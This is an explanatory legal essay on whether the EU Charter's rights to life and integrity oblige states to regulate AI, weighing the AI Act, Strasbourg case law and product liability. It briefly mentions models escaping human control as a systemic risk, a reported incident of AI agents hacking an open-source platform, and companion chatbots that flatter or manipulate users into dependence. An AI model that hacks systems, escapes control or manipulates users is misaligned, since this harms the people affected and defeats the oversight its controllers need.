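# The right to life in the EU Charter and the safety of AI systems

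## What the Charter, the AI Act and product liability law each protect

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is the EU's bill of rights. Article 2 guarantees the right to life, and Article 3 guarantees the right to physical and mental integrity. The drafters finished the text in 2000 and did not have AI in mind. Some lawyers, officials and researchers now argue that these two rights oblige public authorities to require safe AI. Others answer that product rules and compensation claims protect people better, that companies and officials weaken rights when they treat them as product risks, or that invoking these rights adds nothing a court could enforce.

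The argument draws on the Charter, the AI Act (the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence), and product liability law, which requires makers of defective products to compensate the people those products harm.

### The Charter

For its first nine years the Charter was a solemn declaration without legal force. On 1 December 2009 it became part of the EU's primary law, which also includes the treaties and which every ordinary EU law must comply with. The Court of Justice judge Allan Rosas gave that date in *When Is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights Applicable at National Level?* (2012) and stressed that the Charter applies only "when EU law is at stake", a restriction that matters a good deal for AI.

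Article 2 contains only the statement that "Everyone has the right to life" and a sentence abolishing the death penalty. Article 3, as reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' online edition, *EU Charter of Fundamental Rights*, establishes a general right to respect for physical and mental integrity. In medicine and biology, it also requires informed consent and prohibits eugenic practices, the sale of body parts and reproductive cloning. The general right is wide enough to cover an injury from a machine, but neither article specifies what an authority has to do about a dangerous product.

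Under Article 51, the Charter always binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, but it binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The same rule applies to regional and local authorities, according to the official Explanations, a commentary from the time of drafting that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights publishes with *Article 51*. The article does not list companies. Whether a person can still invoke some Charter rights against a company is a separate question, known as horizontal effect. Article 51 also gives the EU no new powers, so the EU could not pass an AI safety law based on the right to life alone and would have to find a power to legislate elsewhere in the treaties.

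Whether the Charter binds a member state depends on what "implementing" EU law means. The European e-Justice Portal's *Part III*, a guide to the Charter's scope, explains that a person can invoke the Charter only if another rule of EU law governs the case. A treaty article that merely allows the EU to legislate on a subject is not enough. But the national law need not have been passed to implement EU law. In *Åkerberg Fransson* (2013), a Swedish fisherman who had given false tax information faced both a tax surcharge and a criminal trial. Sweden had passed its penalties law before it joined the EU, but the Court of Justice still applied the Charter because EU law obliged Sweden to collect value added tax in full and prevent evasion, and the penalties served that end.

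An authority enforcing the AI Act and a parliament setting the penalties the Act requires must therefore both respect the Charter. The Charter does not apply to a national decision about AI that no EU rule covers.

Most Charter rights can be limited. Under Article 52(1), a limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate (European Union, 2012). It must also serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights.

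EU lawmakers applied this test in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, along with systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The bans are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the digital omnibus on AI. Recital 14, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the law, treats the bans as interferences with two Charter rights, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The lawmakers justified the interferences by the rights of victims, including the right to integrity, and by the bans' narrow drafting. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and the maker of a general image generator breaks either ban only if the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recital does not cite Article 2, the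 right to life, but any safety rule made to protect life would also restrict what companies may do and would have to pass the same test.

### The Convention and the two courts

The Charter's two sentences on the right to life give little detail. Most of the right's content comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is an older and larger organisation than the EU and separate from it. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, although EU law may protect people further.

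Article 2 of the Charter corresponds to Article 2 of the Convention. The Explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces with *Article 2*, trace the first sentence of the Charter article to this one in the Convention: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The Charter leaves out the last five words, which require some law to exist that protects life. If the two articles mean the same, that requirement still applies under the Charter. The words matter because the European Court of Human Rights has read positive obligations into the Convention article, which are duties on the state to act to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it.

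The Convention's exceptions also apply to the Charter right. A killing does not violate the right if it results from force that was "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or to put down a riot. These exceptions are far narrower than the general test in Article 52(1), and none of them covers a death caused by a faulty product.

Unlike the right to life, the right to integrity in Article 3 of the Charter has no matching article in the European Convention on Human Rights, so no single Convention article shows what it requires. Article 3 of the Convention prohibits torture, which the Charter covers in Article 4, and the European Court of Human Rights handles many injuries to physical and mental integrity under the right to private life.

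The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the EU's own court. It can review whether an EU law respects the Charter, and a national court that is unsure about the Charter can ask it for a preliminary ruling, as the European Commission's *When does the Charter apply?* explains. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, belongs to the Council of Europe and applies the Convention. It hears complaints by individuals against states, normally after the national courts have finished with the case. Every EU member state is a party to the Convention, but the EU itself is not, so nobody can bring a complaint in Strasbourg against the European Commission or the EU legislature. In practice, most of the case law defining the right to life comes from Strasbourg, but the Luxembourg court makes the final decision on whether an EU measure such as the AI Act complies with that right.

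### The AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is legally a single-market law. It rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to adopt measures "aimed at improving the functioning of the ..." (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A second basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports a few rules on police use of AI. Some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and EU lawmakers feared that these would differ from country to country.

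The AI Act's purpose clause has the same order of priorities. In the version of *Article 1* that the European Commission publishes, it begins with the internal market and the uptake of AI, then adds a high level of protection for "health, safety, fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter". Lawmakers considered a broad range of harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm (recital 5).

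Because the AI Act has a single-market basis, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it (recital 1). Recital 9 allows national laws that pursue legitimate public interests other than the Act's own, such as labour law and the protection of minors. But the Act itself pursues health and safety, so a government that believed the right to life called for stricter safety requirements would probably struggle to justify them under that exception.

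Lawmakers sorted AI systems into tiers by risk. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers on the Act, describes them as follows:

- **Prohibited practices.** These include social scoring, manipulation through subliminal techniques, and predicting that an individual will commit a crime purely from a profile.
- **High-risk AI systems.** A system can enter this tier in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU product law already covers, or be such a product itself, as with some medical devices, robots and drones (Annex I of the Act). Or its maker may intend it for a sensitive use on a separate list (Annex III), which covers parts of policing, hiring, credit and education, and also safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.
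- **Systems with transparency duties.** Chatbots and deepfakes are the usual examples.
- **Everything else.** Most AI systems are here, and the Act adds no further duties.

The AI Act's heavy obligations apply to high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible, achieve adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets these requirements. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need an independent body. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends for it. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because some users come to depend on it in a mental health crisis, although such dependence is one of the more obvious ways AI can damage someone's mental integrity.

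The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which many AI systems run. All providers have to document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and respect copyright. Further rules cover the most capable models, which carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Of everything in the Act, these further rules most directly address dangers that could kill large numbers of people. The Commission's examples of systemic risk are help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

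Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a company. The Act therefore does not cover AI weapons, the only AI systems that people build to kill. *Recital 24* (on artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the reasons for the exclusion, which are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law governs the conduct of war. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, criticises the exclusion because national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not. The exclusion probably also removes much of the Charter's protection in this area, because the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. The Convention still binds them.

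### What applies in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages, and the digital omnibus moved several of the dates. The schedule below comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the date for older general-purpose models, which comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

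| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions; duties on staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
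| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I products |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions and transparency rules apply, and providers of newer models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Without the omnibus, those for systems listed in Annex III would have applied since August 2026. AI in a medical device or a lift is still subject to the older safety law for that product, but not yet to the AI-specific requirements.

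EU lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which experts write at the Commission's request. A company that follows these technical standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. Many governments were late too, and by the Future of Privacy Forum's count in the summer of 2026, only a handful had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. In recital 40 of the omnibus, the EU concluded that keeping the old date would raise implementation costs too much.

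The postponement also affects systems sold after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An unsafe design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though other product law may still apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

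### Safety rules, liability and rights

Suppose a public hospital buys an infusion pump whose AI software sets the dose of a painkiller and occasionally sets it ten times too high.

Product safety law applies first, before anyone is hurt. Before selling the pump, the maker has to look for such faults, reduce the risk and show that the pump meets the legal requirements. It also has to monitor the pump after sale. If reports of overdoses come in, an authority can order the pump off the market even if nobody has died.

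Product liability law applies only after a defective product has caused harm. If a defective pump causes a patient's death, for example, the family can claim compensation from the maker. Recital 9 of the AI Act preserves the right to compensation under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, for which lawmakers have since adopted a successor. The prospect of paying compensation may well make companies more careful beforehand.

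Under the Charter and the Convention, the family's fundamental rights complaint is against public authorities rather than the pump's maker. The issues include whether the legislature had adequate rules for pumps of this kind, whether the regulator knew about earlier overdoses and left the pump in use, and whether anyone properly investigated the death. Such issues can arise before, during and after the harm, and the maker's own fault does not settle them.

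In practice, these protections overlap. Providers of high-risk systems will have to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and public bodies that use some of these systems will have to assess the effect on people's rights before first use. A regulator that withdraws the pump is enforcing product safety law and, on some views, may also be fulfilling a duty under the right to life.

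Whether the right to life adds a duty that safety rules and liability lack matters mainly when the rules or their enforcement fall short. Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 and August 2028, and exempted unchanged older designs, because standards and authorities were not ready. If the right to life only restates what product law already provides, the delay was a policy choice that people can oppose by voting or lobbying. If the right requires authorities to have effective rules in place against a known danger to life, the delay needs a justification that a court could examine, and compensating the bereaved would not fully satisfy that duty.

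## The view that the right to life obliges states to make AI safe

People who think the right to life requires effective rules against known dangers argue from the Charter to AI regulation in seven steps:

1. Everyone has the right to life.
2. The law has to protect that right, so a state must act to protect life as well as refrain from taking it.
3. This positive obligation covers dangers that private people and companies create.
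4. Where an activity is dangerous, the state must have rules that fit the danger, and must enforce them.
5. Some AI systems endanger life, and the authorities know this or ought to know it.
6. Existing laws do not control the danger well enough.
7. The state must therefore regulate those AI systems.

The argument depends most on step 5. The European Court of Human Rights established steps 2 to 4 in judgments about a stalker, a rubbish tip and a mudslide, but step 5 is a claim about AI, and supporters have to prove it separately for each kind of system. A handful of incident reports would be enough for the infusion pump that sets a dose ten times too high. For a general-purpose model that might help someone make a pathogen, the evidence consists mostly of tests and forecasts, and lawyers disagree about how certain a danger must be.

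### The operational duty

The operational duty requires authorities to take practical steps against a real and immediate risk to life that they know about or ought to know about. The European Court of Human Rights set it out in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paget-Lewis, a London teacher, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In the spring of 1987 the school told the police about its worries. Over the following months someone repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home, and Paget-Lewis allegedly told education officials that he would "do a sort of Hungerford", referring to the town where a gunman had killed 16 people that August. In March 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, Ali.

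The British government accepted that a duty to prevent such attacks could exist, but argued that only gross dereliction or wilful disregard by the police would breach it. The Court rejected that standard as too rigid. Under the Court's test, an applicant has to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of one or more identified people, and failed to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted it.

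The Osmans still lost, because the Court found no "decisive stage" at which the police should have realised that the family's lives were in danger. A psychiatrist had seen the teacher three times and found no mental illness, no evidence tied him to the vandalism, and the Court thought his Hungerford remark more likely referred to the deputy headmaster. The Court also noted that the police had to respect the presumption of innocence, and that a search or an arrest might not have stopped him. The test has remained hard to meet. *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?* (Briggs, 2022) compares later decisions in Strasbourg and the United Kingdom and argues that judges praise the right to life as fundamental but interpret the operational duty restrictively.

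For AI, the operational duty works best where a regulator already has reports about a particular product. If a medical devices authority learns that one model of infusion pump has given several overdoses, it knows of a real risk, the patients attached to those pumps are a definite group, and it has the power to withdraw the pump. The duty is much less useful for a chatbot with tens of millions of users, a few of whom are suicidal, because the authority cannot tell who they are and only the company sees their messages.

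### The framework duty

The framework duty requires the state to have and enforce laws that protect the public from dangerous activities. It applies before any specific victim can be identified, which makes it the more promising basis for AI regulation.

The leading case is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). A municipal rubbish tip in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul had operated since the early 1970s in breach of technical standards, and slum housing had grown up beside it. In May 1991 experts warned a local court that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. Istanbul City Council opposed a recommendation from the prime minister's environment office to bring the site up to standard, and later a district mayor's attempt to have it closed. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993. The applicant lost nine relatives, and two mayors received suspended fines worth about €9.70.

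Turkey warned the Court that a broad reading of the right to life would make living near an airport or a nuclear power station a potential violation. The Court answered that the positive obligation applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may put life at stake, and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. A state has this duty regardless of how dangerous the activity is or who is at fault, though both factors help to decide whether the state has breached it.

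That passage supplies step 3 of the argument, but the facts of the case support the step less strongly than the wording does. The authorities themselves controlled the tip, and the Court counted that against them. A private company training a model is further from the state. Still, such a complaint is not only about the operator's conduct. *Asserting the Right to Life*, a German Law Journal article on the case, explains that the victims of industrial activity challenge the state's legal machinery. The question would be whether the state had adequate rules for the company, whoever owned it.

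In *Öneryıldız*, Turkey had safety rules for rubbish tips, but the Court still found a violation because the authorities had let the tip open and run in breach of them, with no coherent system of supervision. By the same reasoning, the EU's AI Act, though long and detailed, would not satisfy the duty if nobody enforced it.

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the framework duty to a natural hazard. Mudslides regularly hit the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus, and one in 1999 damaged the dam that protected it. Between August 1999 and July 2000, the regional authorities received four written warnings. The agency that monitored the mountains asked them to repair the dam or, failing that, to set up observation posts so that people could evacuate in time. The authorities did neither and gave the Court no reason. The mudslide of July 2000 killed eight people, and money to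 rebuild the defences arrived the following year.

Some of the applicants in *Budayeva* had survived a mudslide without losing a relative. The Court still examined their complaints under the right to life, because the mudslide had plainly threatened their physical safety. Someone nearly killed by a dangerous AI system could therefore rely on the same right.

In both judgments, the Court listed what a state's rules for a dangerous activity must cover and added a duty to investigate deaths. The table shows each item with a plausible counterpart for AI and the nearest provision in the AI Act.

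| The framework duty covers | Counterpart for AI | Nearest provision in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Approval before release | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which some providers carry out themselves; no approval for general-purpose models |
| Setting up | Rules on design, training data and testing | Risk management and documentation for high-risk systems; evaluation of models with systemic risk |
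| Operation | Rules on use once the system is in service | Human oversight; duties on organisations that use high-risk systems |
| Security | Protection against hacking, theft of the model and loss of control | Cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk |
| Supervision | An authority with the expertise to inspect and the power to withdraw | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models |
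| Public information | Telling people what risks a system poses to them | Notice that a user is dealing with AI; a public database of many high-risk systems |
| Investigation of deaths | An independent inquiry with access to logs and to the model | Reports of serious incidents, which the provider itself must investigate |

The Act has provisions for every row of the table, although its high-risk requirements do not apply yet. It comes closest to the Court's list on setting up, operation and security. It does less on licensing, since nobody has to approve a general-purpose model before its release, even one that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. That is not necessarily a breach, because the Court asks for rules that "govern" licensing and leaves their form to the state.

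Warning people of a danger does not by itself fulfil the state's duty to protect their lives. Turkey had not told the residents of Ümraniye about the methane, but the Court added that telling them would not have been enough without practical measures to reduce the danger. By the same reasoning, a warning on a chatbot's opening screen would not fulfil the duty if the state could have required a safer design.

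The largest gap is in the last row, on investigations. After a death from a dangerous activity, the Court requires the authorities to open an independent and impartial official investigation on their own initiative. The investigation must be able to establish what went wrong in the regulatory system and which officials were involved, and criminal penalties must be possible where the findings justify them. The Court reasoned that public authorities are often the only ones with enough knowledge to explain a complex accident. With AI, the provider has much of that knowledge because it holds the logs, the test results and the model. A provider's report on its own incident cannot replace an official investigation. National prosecutors can open one under ordinary criminal law, but they would need the power to obtain the provider's records and someone able to interpret them.

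In *Budayeva*, the prosecutor decided within a week of the disaster not to open a criminal investigation, so the families had to prove the state's negligence in the civil courts. The Court objected that the facts they had to prove were "beyond the reach of private individuals". A family trying to prove why a model gave a particular answer would be in much the same position.

### What the duty cannot require

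The Court has limited the positive obligation from the start. In *Osman* it held that the obligation must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities", who have to choose between priorities with finite resources. It repeated the limit in *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva*, and added that states generally have a choice of means, so a state that has not taken one particular measure may still fulfil its duty by another.

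The limit did not excuse Turkey, because a gas-extraction system at the tip would have been effective without diverting excessive resources. It did not excuse Russia either, where the authorities had "ended up by taking no measures at all". In *Budayeva* the Court also gave states more leeway over natural disasters than over dangerous activities "of a man-made nature". AI is man-made, so a government could not claim the wider leeway.

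For AI, this probably means that a court could require a state to have some effective system for testing and supervising dangerous products. It could hardly require a particular computing threshold, a licence for every large model or a halt to training. Those are choices of means, so people who want them have to persuade a legislature.

The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules is an intermediate case. Lawmakers at least gave reasons for the delay, whereas Russia gave none for leaving the dam unrepaired, and older product safety law still applies in the meantime. A court would probably accept such a delay. It would be less likely to excuse an authority that knew an AI product was killing people but left it on sale because the new rules did not yet apply.

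Other people's rights also limit what a state can do to protect life. In *Osman* the Court said the police must respect due process and private life while preventing crime. A law that made every chatbot company scan private conversations for signs of suicidal intent might save lives, but it would interfere with the privacy of every user who was in no danger.

### How the duty enters EU law

*Osman*, *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* are judgments on the Convention. They apply to the Charter's right to life through Article 52(3), which gives Charter rights the same meaning as the Convention rights they correspond to. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice described a Convention right as "the minimum threshold of protection" for interpreting the corresponding Charter right. If that minimum includes the operational duty and the framework duty, the EU institutions owe both, and so do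 the member states when they implement EU law.

The Charter matters here because it binds the EU institutions, which can change the AI Act. The Act largely prevents member states from adding their own safety requirements for AI systems. A government that thought the Act too weak to protect life could therefore have a duty under the Convention that EU law stopped it from fulfilling alone.

The Court of Justice has also recognised positive obligations directly under the Charter, though in a very different setting. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain data about everyone's communications. Belgium's Constitutional Court suggested that the Belgian law fulfilled a positive obligation to protect children from sexual abuse. The Court of Justice held that the right to liberty and security in Article 6 does not oblige authorities to take specific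 measures against crime, but that positive obligations may arise from Article 3 (the right to integrity), Article 4 (the ban on torture) and Article 7 (private life). It cited *Osman* among its authorities.

Supporters of a duty to make AI safe can infer from this that the right to integrity is more than a ban on mistreatment by officials, but the passage gives them only limited support. The Court was discussing crimes against children and other vulnerable people, it wrote that obligations "may" arise, and it did not name Article 2 there. Despite these positive obligations, the Court ruled out blanket data retention as a general preventive measure and allowed it only for a limited time, under a serious threat to national security. For fighting serious crime, it permitted retention that targeted particular people or places.

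### Mental integrity, manipulation and companion chatbots

The right to life covers a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, but not obviously one that leaves him isolated, dependent and unable to sleep. The right to integrity in Article 3 of the Charter covers the second case, at least on its wording, because it protects mental as well as physical integrity and does not require death or bodily injury.

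This matters most for manipulative systems and for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner in conversations that may last months. A companion chatbot can harm a user while working as designed, if the design rewards time spent talking, whereas physical products usually injure people by failing. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, an online handbook on both treaties and AI, supports a similar concern under the Convention. It treats personal autonomy as a principle for interpreting Convention rights and concludes that people should keep control over how AI affects their lives.

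EU lawmakers have already prohibited the worst cases. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It thereby leads someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
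- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban fits a chatbot that invents an emergency to make a lonely user hand over his savings, but it is poorly suited to dependence that builds slowly. A companion that flatters its user every evening may use no technique that anyone could call purposefully manipulative, and the harm may come from many small choices to keep talking. A neighbouring ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It would help a child, but it does not mention loneliness or grief.

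The right to integrity therefore adds most for general chatbots, which are usually neither banned nor classed as high-risk. If positive obligations do arise from Article 3, lawmakers would have to explain why neither category covers a design that foreseeably damages users' mental health. An authority would not have to show that the user will die, but it would still have to show that the chatbot caused the damage, which is difficult when many of the heaviest users were unhappy before they started using it.

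### Who makes the argument

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of outside experts appointed by the Commission, put forward an early version of this view in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). One of the four ethical principles in the guidelines was the prevention of harm, which meant that AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse. The group linked this principle to the protection of physical and mental integrity in Article 3 of the Charter, but it did not claim that the Charter obliges states to regulate. The guidelines were voluntary and meant mainly for the people who build and use AI.

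The UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the right to life also supports the legal argument. The Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty to which every EU member state is a party. In *General comment no. 36* (2019), it wrote that the treaty's right to life requires states to use due diligence to protect people's lives from private persons and bodies whose conduct is not attributable to the state. The Committee said that this duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies.

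"Reasonably foreseeable" is a looser standard than the "real and immediate" risk in *Osman*, and it suits AI better, since many feared harms are foreseeable without being immediate. The Committee also reads jurisdiction broadly. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), a state owes duties to people abroad if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. But general comments do not bind states as judgments do, and Article 52(3) of the Charter refers to the Convention, not the Covenant. An EU court could cite the Committee's reading as support but would not have to adopt it.

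A Council of Europe handbook explicitly applies the doctrine of positive obligations to AI. It says these obligations may require states to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and to have sanctions available, even where the threat comes from a private company. It cites *Osman* for the duty to protect people from foreseeable risks. This is more a prediction than a statement of current law, since the handbook uses "may" throughout and predicts that the Strasbourg court will apply the Convention to AI cases.

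The most prominent advocate is Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose emphasis changed during 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he told UN News (2026) that human rights offer a framework for safe AI and called for impact assessments from the design stage onwards. At the time he saw inequity, bias and discrimination as the main human rights risks. In June his office published a report centred on due diligence, covering states' obligations across an AI system's whole life, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. By 7 September he was warning of an "existential risk to humanity" and asking for independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI, as Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*.

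A week later, on 14 September, he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", as quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He named the right to life among the rights that unchecked AI development threatens. States that host the leading companies, he wrote, have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly and hold them accountable. He asked for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, verification of what AI systems can do, and human rights due diligence. He wanted the governance of frontier models "grounded in international human rights law", according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

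Türk's measures match the framework duty well. Incident reporting is especially important to the argument because the operational duty depends on what the authorities know or ought to know. A state that never asks companies about dangerous failures will often know little that it could act on. The framework duty closes that loophole by requiring procedures for identifying shortcomings in the activity.

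Türk's "particular obligation" of host states has a weaker basis in European law. The nearest Strasbourg authority, which the Council of Europe handbook cites, is *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), where the Court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance with people's rights. That case was about the British police keeping DNA profiles and fingerprints, so the state itself was using the technology. Türk also identified the leading companies as American and Chinese, and neither the Charter nor the Convention binds the United States or China. EU governments would have to rely on their duty to protect people in Europe from what those companies sell there.

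On step 5, Türk's statements warn of a danger but do not describe it in detail. In his speech of 7 September, he did not elaborate on the nature of the existential risk. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'* reported that his spokeswoman mentioned disruption to critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and an incident in July in which OpenAI agents hacked an open-source platform. After these warnings, a government could no longer plead that it had heard nothing. But the Turkish report of 1991 named a site, a gas and a missing safety system, and the monitoring agency in the Caucasus named a dam and asked for observation posts. Warnings about frontier AI rarely identify a remedy as specific as a ventilation shaft, which makes it harder for a court to find that the authorities failed to take a step that would have worked.

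### Negative rights as limits on AI systems

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) want AI systems themselves to respect the right to life, as a limit on what a system may do whatever its goal. They confine the proposal to negative rights, which protect people from harmful interference. They leave positive rights, which entitle people to something such as education, to the state. It is reasonable to require every robotic vacuum cleaner not to injure anybody, but it would make little sense to require it to advance the right to education.

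To make the limits definite, they borrow from the way courts work. A convention would list the protected rights, starting with those already widely agreed on, such as the right to life and the protection of property. An adjudication system would rule on disputed behaviour, and an action would comply with human rights if and only if that system would judge that it did. The AI would learn to predict the rulings and discard any plan it expected the system to rule against. This is a machine learning classification task, with the adjudicators' decisions as the correct answers. Human adjudicators would hear only a small minority of cases.

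Such a limit is attractive because it could apply to situations no lawmaker had foreseen. Regulators usually write narrow rules after particular problems have occurred, and a capable AI system may find a harmful plan that no rule covers. States also disagree far less about killing than about human values in general, so an international agreement on these limits might be possible.

The main weakness is technical. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer no concrete method, and that parts of the argument assume future systems that can predict the consequences of their actions well. Even a system with a perfect classifier may correctly predict that a court would condemn a plan and carry it out anyway, unless its developers have found a way to make the prediction govern its behaviour. Reliable control of that kind is much of what AI safety researchers are still trying to achieve.

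The proposal also depends on the positive obligation that it seems to avoid. A company has little reason to build in costly limits if its competitors do not, so Bajgar and Horenovsky want binding regulation to require such limits. Somebody has to adopt that regulation, set up the adjudicators and check that the systems comply. If a state must do this because of the right to life, the argument relies on step 4 again.

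## The view that product liability is the better tool

Arguments from the right to life end with a demand on a public authority. Supporters of product liability would rather direct that demand at the company that built the system. If an infusion pump gave a patient a fatal overdose, the family would not have to prove what a ministry or police force knew and when, a question that took up much of *Osman* and *Budayeva*. Nor would the family have to exhaust national remedies before its claim could be heard, as applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must.

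### The case for liability

A liability claim has a definite defendant. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 law, makes the manufacturer liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the product. A distributor that fails to name any of these within a month of being asked becomes liable itself.

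EU product liability law is useful against American and Chinese developers, whose home governments owe no duties under the Charter or the Convention, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU. It works less well for a chatbot that people reach through a website, because there may be no importer or warehouse in the EU, and a judgment against a company without European assets is hard to collect.

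The wrong is also easier to define than a breach of a positive obligation. A court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. Recital 2 of the directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to reach a "fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. Otherwise the patient attached to the faulty pump would bear the loss.

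A maker that expects to pay damages for harm has a reason to prevent it. A regulator who wants safer pumps has to work out in advance which tests or alarms to require, but a court that awards damages can leave that choice to the maker, who knows the product best and can take any precaution that costs less than the claims it avoids.

Liability rules can also take effect without technical standards. Late standards helped to delay the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but the new liability rules are due to start on 9 December 2026. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, Januschewsky (2026) considers these rules more important than the AI Act for small firms that build their own software.

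The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022), which never became law, describes safety and liability as "two sides of the same coin". According to the memorandum, liability gives companies an economic incentive to follow safety rules, but the only support it cites is the Commission's own impact assessment for the AI Act. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet measured this incentive for AI.

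Even some of the people most worried about AI find this view persuasive. In its *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, recommended strict liability (liability without fault) for both high-risk and general-purpose systems. One of its reasons was that liability rules encourage developers to make safer products.

### How a claim works under the new directive

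The 1985 directive already imposed liability without fault, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by defining software as a product. Under recital 13, it makes no difference whether the customer installs the software on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and so does the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act. The directive covers products that a business supplies commercially for free, such as a free chatbot, but not free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity.

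Under recital 13, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. The maker of a chatbot that told a user how to harm himself could therefore argue that its answers are information, like the text of a book. Courts will have to settle the question, but that argument is probably wrong, because the answers come from running the software and, according to the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution".

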